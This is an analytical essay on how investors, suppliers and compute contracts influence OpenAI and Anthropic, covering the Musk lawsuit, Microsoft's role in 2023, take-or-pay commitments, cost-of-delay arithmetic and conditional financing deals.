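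The trial did not settle the dispute. In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had dismissed two claims against Microsoft but let one go to trial, the claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted OpenAI's alleged breach of its duty as a charity. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* lists her reasons. In 2018 Scott had written that he could not imagine OpenAI's donors had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Notes from a 2020 meeting at Microsoft included the words "we are effectively owning", presumably about OpenAI. Microsoft also knew by 2022 that OpenAI was considering removing the nonprofit from formal control. At summary judgment, the judge had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk, so her order established only that a jury could find that Microsoft knew of a breach.

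On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason (eWeek, *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit After Jury Says He Sued ‘Too Late’*). Microsoft welcomed the decision to dismiss the claims "as untimely", and Musk promised to appeal.

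Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. But the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission or whether Microsoft had knowingly helped. Even a verdict on those points would not have settled whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI in November 2023, because a company can aid a breach without controlling the organization that commits it, and influence can be lawful. The UK regulator's finding that Microsoft had a high degree of influence but not control bears more directly on that question.

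### Why the directors gave way

OpenAI's employees began threatening to leave before Microsoft offered to hire them. Several researchers, including the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned on Friday night. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign too. Many were loyal to Altman, and the directors had barely explained why they fired him.

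Employees also had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, whatever Microsoft did. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many of them sell shares worth millions of dollars. Thrive put the deal on hold after Altman was fired and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave OpenAI more credible. Resigning would normally have put their salaries and unvested shares at risk. The employees' letter said they might join the new Microsoft subsidiary, and Scott then publicly promised them jobs at Microsoft with matching pay. In terms of the bargaining model, Microsoft improved the employees' outside option and so weakened the directors' position.

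Altman might well have returned without Microsoft's help. Nadella feared that the staff would go to Google or xAI, which implies that they had other options. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, later testified that he thought OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. Any large employer willing to hire the staff could have created that danger, but few could have matched Microsoft's offer within three days, because Microsoft already ran OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology. Without that offer, the directors might have had more time to find a chief executive whom the staff would accept.

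Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was a threat to the directors, whether or not Nadella meant it as one, and Microsoft took real steps to carry it out. There is good but incomplete evidence that the offer changed the directors' decision. Microsoft very probably made Altman's return faster and more likely, but the employees' loyalty and the share sale could have been enough to bring him back without Microsoft's help.

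The evidence that Microsoft influenced the choice of directors is weaker. Microsoft objected to Greene, who did not join the board, but nobody has shown that the outgoing directors wanted her. Desmond-Hellmann joined after Nadella suggested her, but OpenAI may have chosen her for other reasons.

The clearest change that followed Microsoft's demands was a smaller one, a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. Nadella asked for governance changes on November 20, and OpenAI announced the seat on November 29. OpenAI had not given Microsoft such a seat in the previous four years of their partnership, and it is hard to see why it would have done so then if Microsoft had not wanted it.

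In the messages GeekWire describes, Microsoft did not ask OpenAI to weaken a safety rule. But when Altman returned, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Toner had checked Altman's claims about safety approvals, and McCauley had learned about the India test from an employee.

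## Fixed payment commitments and the cost of delay

Microsoft's executives told OpenAI what they wanted in November 2023, but a large bill could influence a lab without a supplier asking for anything. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and OpenAI's compute contracts are about as large as Anthropic's. A lab that owes this much whether or not it releases a model might release the model sooner to bring in money. That would depend on which payments it could avoid and how much cash it has.

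### Minimums, rents, maximums and estimates

Under a take-or-pay commitment, a lab must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to spend a minimum amount with Google by July 2033, and "if our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference", according to the prospectus passage quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026).

Suppliers want these terms because they have fixed bills of their own. Oracle has signed $260 billion of leases that have not yet begun, mostly for data centres and generally for 15 to 19 years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). Oracle will still owe the rent if its customers leave before those leases end.

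An equipment lease works much like a take-or-pay contract. Anthropic pays rent on racks of Google's TPU chips for five years, however much it uses them. It can leave other contracts more easily, such as the SpaceX contract, which requires 90 days' notice, and it pays Nscale only for delivered capacity. The table lists Anthropic's largest compute contracts, using terms collected by Tom's Hardware and some newer amounts from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

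| Supplier | Amount | What the amount is | When Anthropic can stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161 billion | Rent, before interest | Only after a default |
| Google | $121 billion | Minimum, to 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion | Maximum, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Minimum, to 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
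| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Minimum, to 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | Maximum, into 2033 | After such a breach, or if Nscale misses delivery or reliability targets |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | Approximate total, into 2034 | After such a breach or missed delivery dates; $34.9 billion also ends if Lambda cannot secure its building in time |
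| AMD | Over $20 billion | Estimate, no fixed sum | If AMD seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |

Headline totals add these amounts together, even though some are minimums and others are maximums. In September 2026, Reuters reported a total of $518 billion from Anthropic's confidential prospectus, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That share matches the contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which then totaled $413.7 billion. The rest was SpaceX's maximum, then $84.5 billion, and the AMD estimate.

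A month later, the New York Times put the total in the public prospectus at up to $807 billion, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Much of the increase came from contracts with Nscale and Lambda, a higher maximum for SpaceX, and $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for more TPUs. IBTimes UK, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), warned against treating the two totals as interchangeable or the larger one as a measure of fixed debts.

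### Anthropic's own total

Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus amendment on November 2, 2026, that it had committed to $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion was due within 12 months of September 30. A second amendment on November 10 raised these figures to $900.9 billion and $70.7 billion, Observer reported.

The total includes the $320 billion in Anthropic's table of contractual obligations, of which $313.8 billion was purchase commitments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Its purchase commitments had been $55 billion at the end of 2025. AIStockWire found that the total also includes an estimated $451.2 billion of future payments on leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not started. The remaining $125 billion or so appears to be commitments signed after September 30. Anthropic left out another $150 billion to $175 billion that it might pay under contracts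 without fixed amounts.

Very little of this total is on Anthropic's balance sheet yet. Companies generally record a lease as a liability only when the building or equipment is ready to use, and a purchase commitment only as the supplier delivers. Anthropic appears to have recorded only about $6 billion, for the leases in the table of contractual obligations. Adding the whole total to Anthropic's debt would overstate that debt, because much of the money isn't due for many years. At 8.5 percent interest, a company could cover a $100 bill due in ten years by setting aside $44 today.

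Anthropic expects $447.5 billion of the total to come due before December 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If about $70 billion is due in the first year, Anthropic's fixed payments will average about $116 billion a year over the next three and a quarter years, roughly two-thirds more than in the first.

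Anthropic has not published the share of this total that it cannot cancel. The closest estimate comes from AIStockWire's list of compute contracts, which excludes data-centre leases. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of the $671.5 billion listed, or about two-thirds, as non-cancellable and $218 billion as partly cancellable. The non-cancellable share was higher in September, before Anthropic added large amounts of capacity from SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic could also avoid some of the data-centre leases, for instance if a landlord fails to get financing or permits.

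Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its stock market listing and a private sale of shares to seven technology companies then brought in about $104.8 billion after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Together, these come to about $237 billion, more than three times the fixed payments due in the year to September 2027.

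### How people have counted OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and the figures reported for it measure different things:

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Late 2025 | Widely reported total of planned spending |
| $600 billion | February 2026 | Target for compute spending by 2030 |
| $665 billion | March 2026 | Purchase commitments in OpenAI's financial statements |
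| $856 billion | July 2026 | Forecast spending on compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
| $730.4 billion | November 2026 | Signed contracts found in suppliers' filings and announcements |

The oldest figure was not a total of binding contracts, although Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025) called it a commitment. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares the February target of $600 billion with the $856 billion in a presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal in July. The July figure is 43 percent higher, but it covers infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the increase may come from the wider definition. Both figures are plans that OpenAI could change without breaking a contract.

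The March figure of $665 billion does count contracts. Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI*, traced it to The Information, whose reporters had reviewed OpenAI's financial statements. Apart from the $665 billion, the statements, apparently unaudited, showed no debt and less than $750 million in lease obligations. OpenAI's debt alone would therefore greatly understate what it had promised to pay.

AIStockWire put OpenAI's contracts at $730.4 billion by adding up what suppliers and OpenAI had announced. It used the same method for Anthropic's $671.5 billion, so these two figures are the fairest comparison between the labs. OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report cited by Cape Fear Advisors, while Anthropic's was about $71 billion. At those rates, OpenAI's contracts equal about 15 years of revenue and Anthropic's about nine.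 The true gap is smaller, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue and OpenAI does not.

OpenAI could cancel part of these commitments, but how much is not public. The documents AIStockWire used give no cancellation terms for $688 billion of the contracts. The other $42.4 billion, with CoreWeave and Cerebras, is partly cancellable.

### Ordering before knowing the demand

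Labs accept these terms because they have to reserve chips long before they need them. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and in that time its revenue can grow many times over or grow much less than expected. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2026 that a lab that planned for tenfold growth in a year and got fivefold would "go bankrupt", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

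Suppose a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue expects $100 billion next year and orders $60 billion of compute. If revenue reaches only $50 billion, the lab cannot pay for the compute out of its sales, even though its business has grown fivefold.

A lab that orders too little compute has to pay short-term prices, as Anthropic did for $5 billion of compute in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter to 58 percent in the third. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, and blamed the change mainly on the short-term compute. But the loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the shortage reduced its profit margin but did not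 by itself cause the loss.

Higher short-term prices give a lab a reason to commit to more capacity than it is sure to need. If reserved capacity costs $1 a unit and short-term capacity costs $1.50, reserving 100 units costs about the same as buying 67 on the short-term market. The reservation is therefore cheaper if the lab ends up needing more than 67 units. A lab can sensibly plan for some idle capacity, and a few months of idle chips do not show that it made a bad deal.

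### What a commitment adds to the cost of delay

Suppose a lab postpones a new model and has no other use for some of the chips it had set aside. Under a take-or-pay contract it has to keep paying for those chips, whereas with pay-as-you-go it would stop renting them.

Let *F* be the lab's fixed payments per year, *d* the length of the delay in days, and *r* the share of its contracted capacity still in use. During the delay, *F* × *d*/365 falls due. The lab would have paid for the share *r* under either contract, so the commitment adds the cost of the rest:

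added cost = *F* × *d*/365 × (1 − *r*)

For Anthropic, *F* is $69.8 billion for the year starting September 30, 2026. Of that, $17.2 billion falls due during a 90-day delay. If 80 percent of the capacity is still in use, $3.4 billion of the $17.2 billion pays for idle chips. At the later average of $116 billion a year, the same delay would waste $5.7 billion.

The result depends heavily on *r*, which is probably close to 1 at Anthropic today. Anthropic is short of compute, so if it held back a new model, it could use the chips to serve its existing models or to do research. It might also save money by renting less short-term compute. While this shortage lasts, delaying a single model should leave few chips idle, and Anthropic's commitments should add little to the cost of the delay.

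A broader halt could cost more. Training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If all of that work stopped for 90 days and the chips stood idle, Anthropic would waste about $11.4 billion. In practice, it could use many of those chips to serve customers, at least until it had met their outstanding demand.

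The formula overstates the cost of a delay for some contracts. Anthropic's minimums with Google and Amazon run for seven and ten years. If Anthropic only has to reach them by the end of the term, it could use less during a three-month delay and make up the difference later. It might also be able to rent idle capacity to others. But the formula also spreads the year's payments evenly, although they are set to increase as suppliers deliver more equipment, so a delay late in the year would cost more than the same delay at the start.

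Lost revenue is a separate cost, because a lab would lose it under pay-as-you-go too. If a new model would add $20 billion a year to Anthropic's revenue, a 90-day delay would forgo $4.9 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing, so the lost profit would be about $3.3 billion. If the chips reserved for the model stood idle, their cost would be added to the lost profit. This wouldn't count the same chips twice, because the $3.3 billion is what remains after subtracting serving costs.

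Some of this revenue would arrive later, and some would go to competitors permanently. Usage-based sales made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers have no long-term contract. If a competitor released a better model during the delay, Anthropic's revenue could fall within weeks, while its minimum payments would stay the same.

### Why a bill owed either way should not cause haste

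The formula compares two kinds of contract. Once a lab has signed one of them, it chooses whether to release a model now or later, and under a take-or-pay contract it owes the same amount either way.

Suppose a lab owes its suppliers 70. It would earn 100 by releasing a model now, or 105 by testing for three more months and avoiding some costly failures. After paying its suppliers, it would keep 30 or 35. If it owed only 20, it would keep 80 or 85. Testing earns 5 more in both cases, so the size of the bill should not affect the decision. A manager who argued that the lab must release the model because it has already paid for the chips would be making the sunk-cost error of basing the decision on money that is gone either way.

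Take-or-pay can still affect a lab that has plenty of money. Under pay-as-you-go, the lab could offset part of the revenue lost to a delay by renting fewer chips, but under take-or-pay it is charged for them either way. However, a lab that delays a model for more testing can run the tests on the idle chips at no extra charge.

The sunk-cost argument holds only if the lab can pay its bills whatever it decides. A lab that is short of cash may have to choose the release that brings in money this quarter, even if waiting would earn more in total. It could borrow to cover the gap, but only if lenders believed the delayed model would succeed.

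### How debt can make a gamble attractive

A lab that might never be able to pay everything it owes has a further reason to take risks. When a company with large debts gambles, its shareholders keep most of the gain if it wins, while its lenders bear much of the loss if it fails. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described this incentive, which economists call risk-shifting, in *Theory of the Firm* (1976).

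Suppose a lab owes its suppliers 100 at the end of the year and has no other assets. If it tests its model first, the lab will be worth 110. If it releases the model now, it has an even chance of being worth 160 or, after a serious failure, 40.

| | Test first | Release now, success | Release now, failure | Release now, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the lab | 110 | 160 | 40 | 100 |
| Suppliers get | 100 | 100 | 40 | 70 |
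| Shareholders get | 10 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

Releasing now reduces the lab's average value by 10, but it raises the shareholders' average payoff from 10 to 30, while suppliers lose 30 on average. If the lab also had 100 in cash, it could pay its suppliers even after a failure. Shareholders would then get 110 by testing first and 100 on average by releasing now, so they would prefer to test.

Stewart Myers identified a related problem, now called debt overhang, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977). A company with too much debt may turn down a worthwhile investment because its lenders would get the benefit. Suppose the lab has released the model, and shareholders could pay 10 for a monitoring system that would limit the damage from a failure. If a failure occurred, the company would be worth 80 with the system and 40 without it. The system is worth 20 on average, twice its cost. But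 80 is still less than the lab owes, so the suppliers would receive the entire benefit and shareholders would have paid 10 for nothing. This problem especially affects safety work, because much of its value comes from limiting losses when things go wrong.

Both theories concern borrowed money, but a compute contract differs from a loan. If a customer stops paying, the supplier can often rent the chips to someone else, so it may lose much less than the contract's full value. A supplier also has a reason to oppose the gamble in the table, since it would lose heavily if the release failed. If a lab were close to bankruptcy, its shareholders might want to release the model while its suppliers preferred to wait. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, but those stakes are too small to offset the loss if Anthropic could not pay them.

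### How close the labs are to that point

Anthropic is currently far from default. According to thezvi, it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and had spent little of the money it had raised. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so lenders see some risk of default but not a large one.

Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its costs other than compute ran at about $22 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding the non-cash donation charge. If neither figure changed, Anthropic would have about $59 billion a year for compute, or $250 billion by the end of 2030. By this rough calculation, that and its $237 billion in cash would just cover the $447.5 billion due by then. If revenue settled below about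 $72 billion a year, Anthropic would have to raise more money or cancel some contracts, perhaps starting with SpaceX's.

So Anthropic could pay its bills for several years without growing at all, but it would use up nearly all its investors' money and still owe about as much again after 2030. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) pointed out that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to earn that spending back. If growth slowed, Anthropic would become a poor investment well before it became unable to pay its bills.

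Epoch AI studied whether labs can borrow enough to keep expanding, using Anthropic as a test case. It found nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and data centres that Anthropic would use. Investors had committed much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged. They lent $4.5 billion without a supplier's guarantee at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on a larger, guaranteed part of the same financing. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

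That finding makes a cash shortage at Anthropic less likely, but it comes from a period when investors were enthusiastic about AI. Suppliers also guaranteed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion lent for chips, so the study mostly shows what Anthropic can borrow with their help. Investors would probably be least willing to lend after a sharp fall in revenue, when a lab would need the money most.

OpenAI is closer to the point where commitments could affect its decisions. In its July presentation, it expected to spend $278 billion more from 2026 to 2030 than it took in, even if annual revenue grew from about $36 billion to $350 billion. That gap is smaller than the roughly $305 billion it forecast in May, but OpenAI still needs investors or lenders to cover it. If a delayed model made them doubt the revenue forecast, OpenAI could lose funding as well as sales.

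In 2025 OpenAI tried to build its own data centres but found that it would have to pay much more to borrow than a company with stronger credit, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. Lenders offered better terms if Oracle signed the lease, so OpenAI turned to partners who would own the buildings. Lenders' doubts can therefore change a lab's decisions, though this decision was about who would own a data centre.

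Neither lab is known to have released a model early because a compute payment was due. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, but it had ample cash and more customers than it could serve at the time. A delay would strain a lab's finances much more if its sales were falling and its chips were already idle.

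## Investment and credit that depend on conditions

A lab that cannot pay its suppliers out of revenue needs investors or lenders, and many of the largest investors and lenders provide the money only after a specified event. An investor who sets such a condition can influence the lab without a vote, because the lab has a reason to make the event happen.

An investor's influence over a lab is usually weaker than the size of the investment suggests, because the lab might be able to sell the same shares to someone else. Suppose an investor will pay a lab $35 billion only if the lab signs a contract with the investor's cloud business. If the lab refuses, it can find another buyer at a price 20 percent lower. It would then have to sell 25 percent more shares to raise the same amount, and the extra shares would be worth $8.75 billion at the original price. So the lab should sign only if the contract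 costs it less than $8.75 billion. A lab with no other investor would accept much worse terms.

Conditions influence a lab most when it is close to meeting them. A lab slightly below a revenue target in the final month before the deadline has a strong reason to rush out a product. That reason goes away once the lab passes the target.

### Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI

On February 27, 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, of which $15 billion was due on March 31. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors with the contract attached, sets out the terms for the other $35 billion. Amazon could buy any part of the remaining shares at any time, at a fixed price of about $688 each. It would have to buy all of them if OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. Amazon blacked out the definition of that event. Its obligation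 to buy would end on December 31, 2028.

Some exceptions were standard. For example, Amazon did not have to pay if OpenAI went bankrupt or agreed to sell itself. Others are secret, including a "Specified Event" and two conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements".

The investment also depended on a collaboration agreement, signed the same day, to offer services using OpenAI's models to Amazon and its cloud customers. If that agreement ended, Amazon would no longer have to pay whatever remained of the $35 billion. GeekWire noted that the agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which company could end it or why. OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion cloud contract and promised to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Amazon. Microsoft's former right of first refusal may have prevented an earlier deal of this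 kind.

Amazon had invested the full $50 billion in OpenAI by the end of July. After the first $15 billion, it invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon gave no reason for paying.

### What the early payment reveals

The Information had reported in February that the conditions might include a stock market listing or OpenAI achieving AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", but that would not rule out a payment that becomes due when OpenAI achieves AGI. LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek article based on Financial Times reporting, describes the possible triggers as a listing or an innovative product and says neither had happened.

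The contract suggests that Amazon paid at least part of the money voluntarily. A Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, but it bought them in at least two parts, before and after June 30. This is not conclusive because Amazon blacked out some words in that clause, and the contract allowed a partial purchase if regulators had approved only some of the shares.

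If Amazon did pay voluntarily, it gave up leverage more than two years before the deadline, because it could no longer threaten to withhold the $35 billion if OpenAI ended the collaboration. It also paid before OpenAI had to make much use of Trainium, since Amazon expects that use to begin increasing in 2027. Amazon might have received something undisclosed in return, or it might have just wanted the shares.

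The listing condition does not seem to have hurried OpenAI either. In July, when Amazon had only just made the final payment, OpenAI was already expected to list in 2027. After that payment, a listing would bring OpenAI no more money under this agreement.

The investment is more likely to have influenced what OpenAI agreed to in February. OpenAI's earlier contract with Amazon was for Nvidia chips, but it promised to use Trainium on the same day that Amazon promised to invest. That timing suggests the two promises were part of one bargain. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to accept, because it needed capacity from some supplier and Amazon said the agreement would lower its costs. Amazon (2026) disclosed in its first-quarter report that the cloud contract includes obligations related to its chips' performance, so OpenAI may have insisted on protection in case Trainium underperformed.

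The contract gave Amazon a right that could hurt OpenAI, which is the first grade of evidence, but there is no sign that Amazon used it. OpenAI may have chosen Trainium because of the investment, but showing this would require knowing which chips it would have ordered without the investment.

### Other conditional deals

The table compares Amazon's deal with eight others. Some pay the lab directly, while others help it borrow or change what it pays.

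| Financing | Trigger | Who controls the trigger | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's $35 billion for OpenAI | A US listing or an undisclosed milestone, unless Amazon pays early | OpenAI for a listing; unclear for the milestone | Listing shares and keeping the Amazon partnership |
| AMD's warrants for OpenAI | Chip purchases, technical milestones and AMD's share price | OpenAI and the stock market | Buying AMD chips and making them work at scale |
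| Nvidia's 2025 plan for OpenAI | Each gigawatt of Nvidia equipment installed | OpenAI and its data-centre partners | Buying Nvidia chips |
| Nvidia's 2026 share purchase | No gigawatt target announced | Not applicable | No particular chip purchase |
| SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI | A corporate restructuring by the end of the year | OpenAI, if Microsoft and two attorneys general did not block it | Restructuring on time |
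| Amazon's credit for Anthropic | Amazon delivers compute | Amazon | Prompt delivery by Amazon |
| Google's $30 billion for Anthropic | Revenue targets | Anthropic and its customers | Earning revenue |
| Broadcom's notes for Anthropic | Rent falls due; terms worsen if revenue is too low | Anthropic and its customers | Leasing Broadcom equipment and earning revenue |
| Broadcom's guarantee to lenders | Anthropic fails to pay its rent | Mainly Anthropic | Leasing Broadcom equipment |

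### Paying a lab to install chips

Vendor financing is money or guarantees from a supplier that help a customer buy the supplier's products. AMD's October 2025 deal with OpenAI is an unusual example, because AMD pays in its own shares. It gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as its purchases of AMD chips grow from one gigawatt to six. It also has to meet technical and commercial milestones, and AMD's share price has to reach a series of targets that ends at $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

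The warrants work like a discount that grows with each order. When OpenAI chooses chips for a new data centre, it has to weigh the AMD shares it would earn along with the chips' price and speed. This could lead it to buy AMD chips it would otherwise have rejected. But adapting its software to AMD's chips makes OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, which improves its position in later negotiations with both companies.

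Two weeks before OpenAI signed with AMD, Nvidia had made a competing offer in a letter of intent. It planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. In February 2026, GeekWire reported, Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion in the same funding round as Amazon. The investment was smaller, but it no longer depended on OpenAI installing Nvidia chips.

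Under the terms in Amazon's first-quarter report, Anthropic could borrow nothing from Amazon at first, and up to $20 billion in credit became available in stages as Amazon delivered compute. Anthropic decides whether to draw the money. In return, Amazon gets notes convertible into shares or, now that Anthropic has listed, ordinary shares. The arrangement expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing.

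Amazon could also invest $5 billion in a later funding round and reduce the credit by the same amount. It appears to have done so. It bought $10 billion of Anthropic shares in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, and LiFO reported that Amazon had paid $18 billion of a possible $33 billion, which leaves $15 billion.

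This design gives Anthropic money at about the time its bills from Amazon rise. But if Amazon delivered late, Anthropic would be short of both chips and credit when it might want to rent replacements from someone else. Amazon would lose revenue too, so it has little reason to deliver late on purpose.

### Broadcom's loans and guarantees

Broadcom agreed in March 2026 to accept up to $42 billion in convertible notes as payment for Anthropic's chip rent. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes and can use them only to pay this rent. The usual interest rate is 9 percent, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The rate is 13 percent for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Over five years, a $1 billion debt would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9 percent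 and $1.90 billion at 13 percent.

UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which draws on Fortune, reports that the higher rate applies if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. Broadcom may then also convert notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price, which would give it shares worth about $118 for every $100 of debt.

The discount on the shares could cost Anthropic's other shareholders more than the extra interest. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* put the chip lease at $125.2 billion over five years, an average of $6.3 billion a quarter. If Anthropic missed the revenue conditions and paid one quarter's rent with notes, the higher interest rate would cost about $250 million in the first year. If Broadcom then converted those notes, it would receive shares worth about $1.1 billion more than the debt.

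Combined, these penalties are much smaller than the $4.9 billion of revenue lost in the earlier example of a 90-day delay. They would matter more if low revenue lasted for several quarters, or if it also delayed Google's $30 billion. Anthropic can avoid the penalties by paying its rent in cash, and it has plenty of cash for now.

The notes are less useful to a lab in serious financial trouble. They become more expensive when revenue falls short of expectations, which is when Anthropic would be most likely to need them. According to Reuters, Anthropic also warned that some defaults could make much of its rent due at once and limit its use of the notes to pay it.

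Broadcom helps Anthropic by giving guarantees to lenders. A separate company borrows money to buy Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. The first deal raised about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees up to $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. A $63 billion deal followed in October.

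Under the October deal, if Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would pay the difference between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Broadcom could owe about $43 billion in total.

Anthropic gets the cheaper borrowing only if it leases equipment that Broadcom supplies, so the guarantee can influence its choice of chips without a clause that specifies them. The guarantee also gives the lenders it covers less reason to examine Anthropic itself, because they can rely on Broadcom. According to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*, some lenders turned down the part of the first deal that Broadcom did not guarantee because they had not seen Anthropic's finances in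 detail. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

### SoftBank's deadline

In March 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion due first and $30 billion at the end of the year. The total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by December 31, a condition unrelated to chips. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the rest in December.

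OpenAI could not meet this condition alone, because Microsoft and the two attorneys general could have delayed the restructuring. With $20 billion at stake, each month of delay became more expensive for OpenAI, which put Microsoft and the attorneys general in a stronger position to ask for concessions. An investor's deadline can therefore give leverage to people unconnected to the investor.

OpenAI had already announced a restructuring plan in December 2024, so the idea did not come from SoftBank. SoftBank's deadline probably made OpenAI more eager to finish in 2025, but OpenAI still changed its original plan in May 2025, when it agreed to leave its nonprofit in control after talks with the attorneys general.

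### Conditions that pull in different directions

A lab with several conditional deals may find that meeting the conditions of one makes it harder to meet those of another. For example, it might have enough spare chips to serve more customers or to train a new model, but not both. If one payment depends on this year's revenue and another on a technical milestone, the lab has to choose which to prioritise. The milestone payment also gives it a reason to declare the milestone reached as early as it plausibly can.

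Rewards for buying chips can affect which chips a lab buys and how many. OpenAI cannot fill the same gigawatt with both AMD and Nvidia chips, so the AMD warrants conflicted with Nvidia's original plan. A lab that buys more chips than it needs to earn a reward also raises its costs, which could make it harder to impress investors before a stock market listing. Listing gives a lab a reason to grow steadily and avoid surprises, and forces it to publish contracts it had kept secret, as happened with Anthropic.

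These conflicts can leave a lab with more freedom than a single large deal would. If it misses one supplier's target, it can still collect money from another. But when demand for AI falls, a lab may miss its revenue targets, postpone its stock market listing and need fewer chips, so it could lose several sources of money at once.

### When a lender sells the equipment

A telecoms case shows how a supplier that lends to a customer can gain control over the customer's decisions. In the late 1990s Lucent lent money to Winstar, a young telecoms company that bought its equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. In 2009 a US appeals court upheld a finding that Lucent had used its power as a lender to make Winstar buy equipment it did not need, so that Lucent could report more sales (*In re Winstar Communications*). Lucent had to return $188 million that Winstar had paid it shortly before the bankruptcy.

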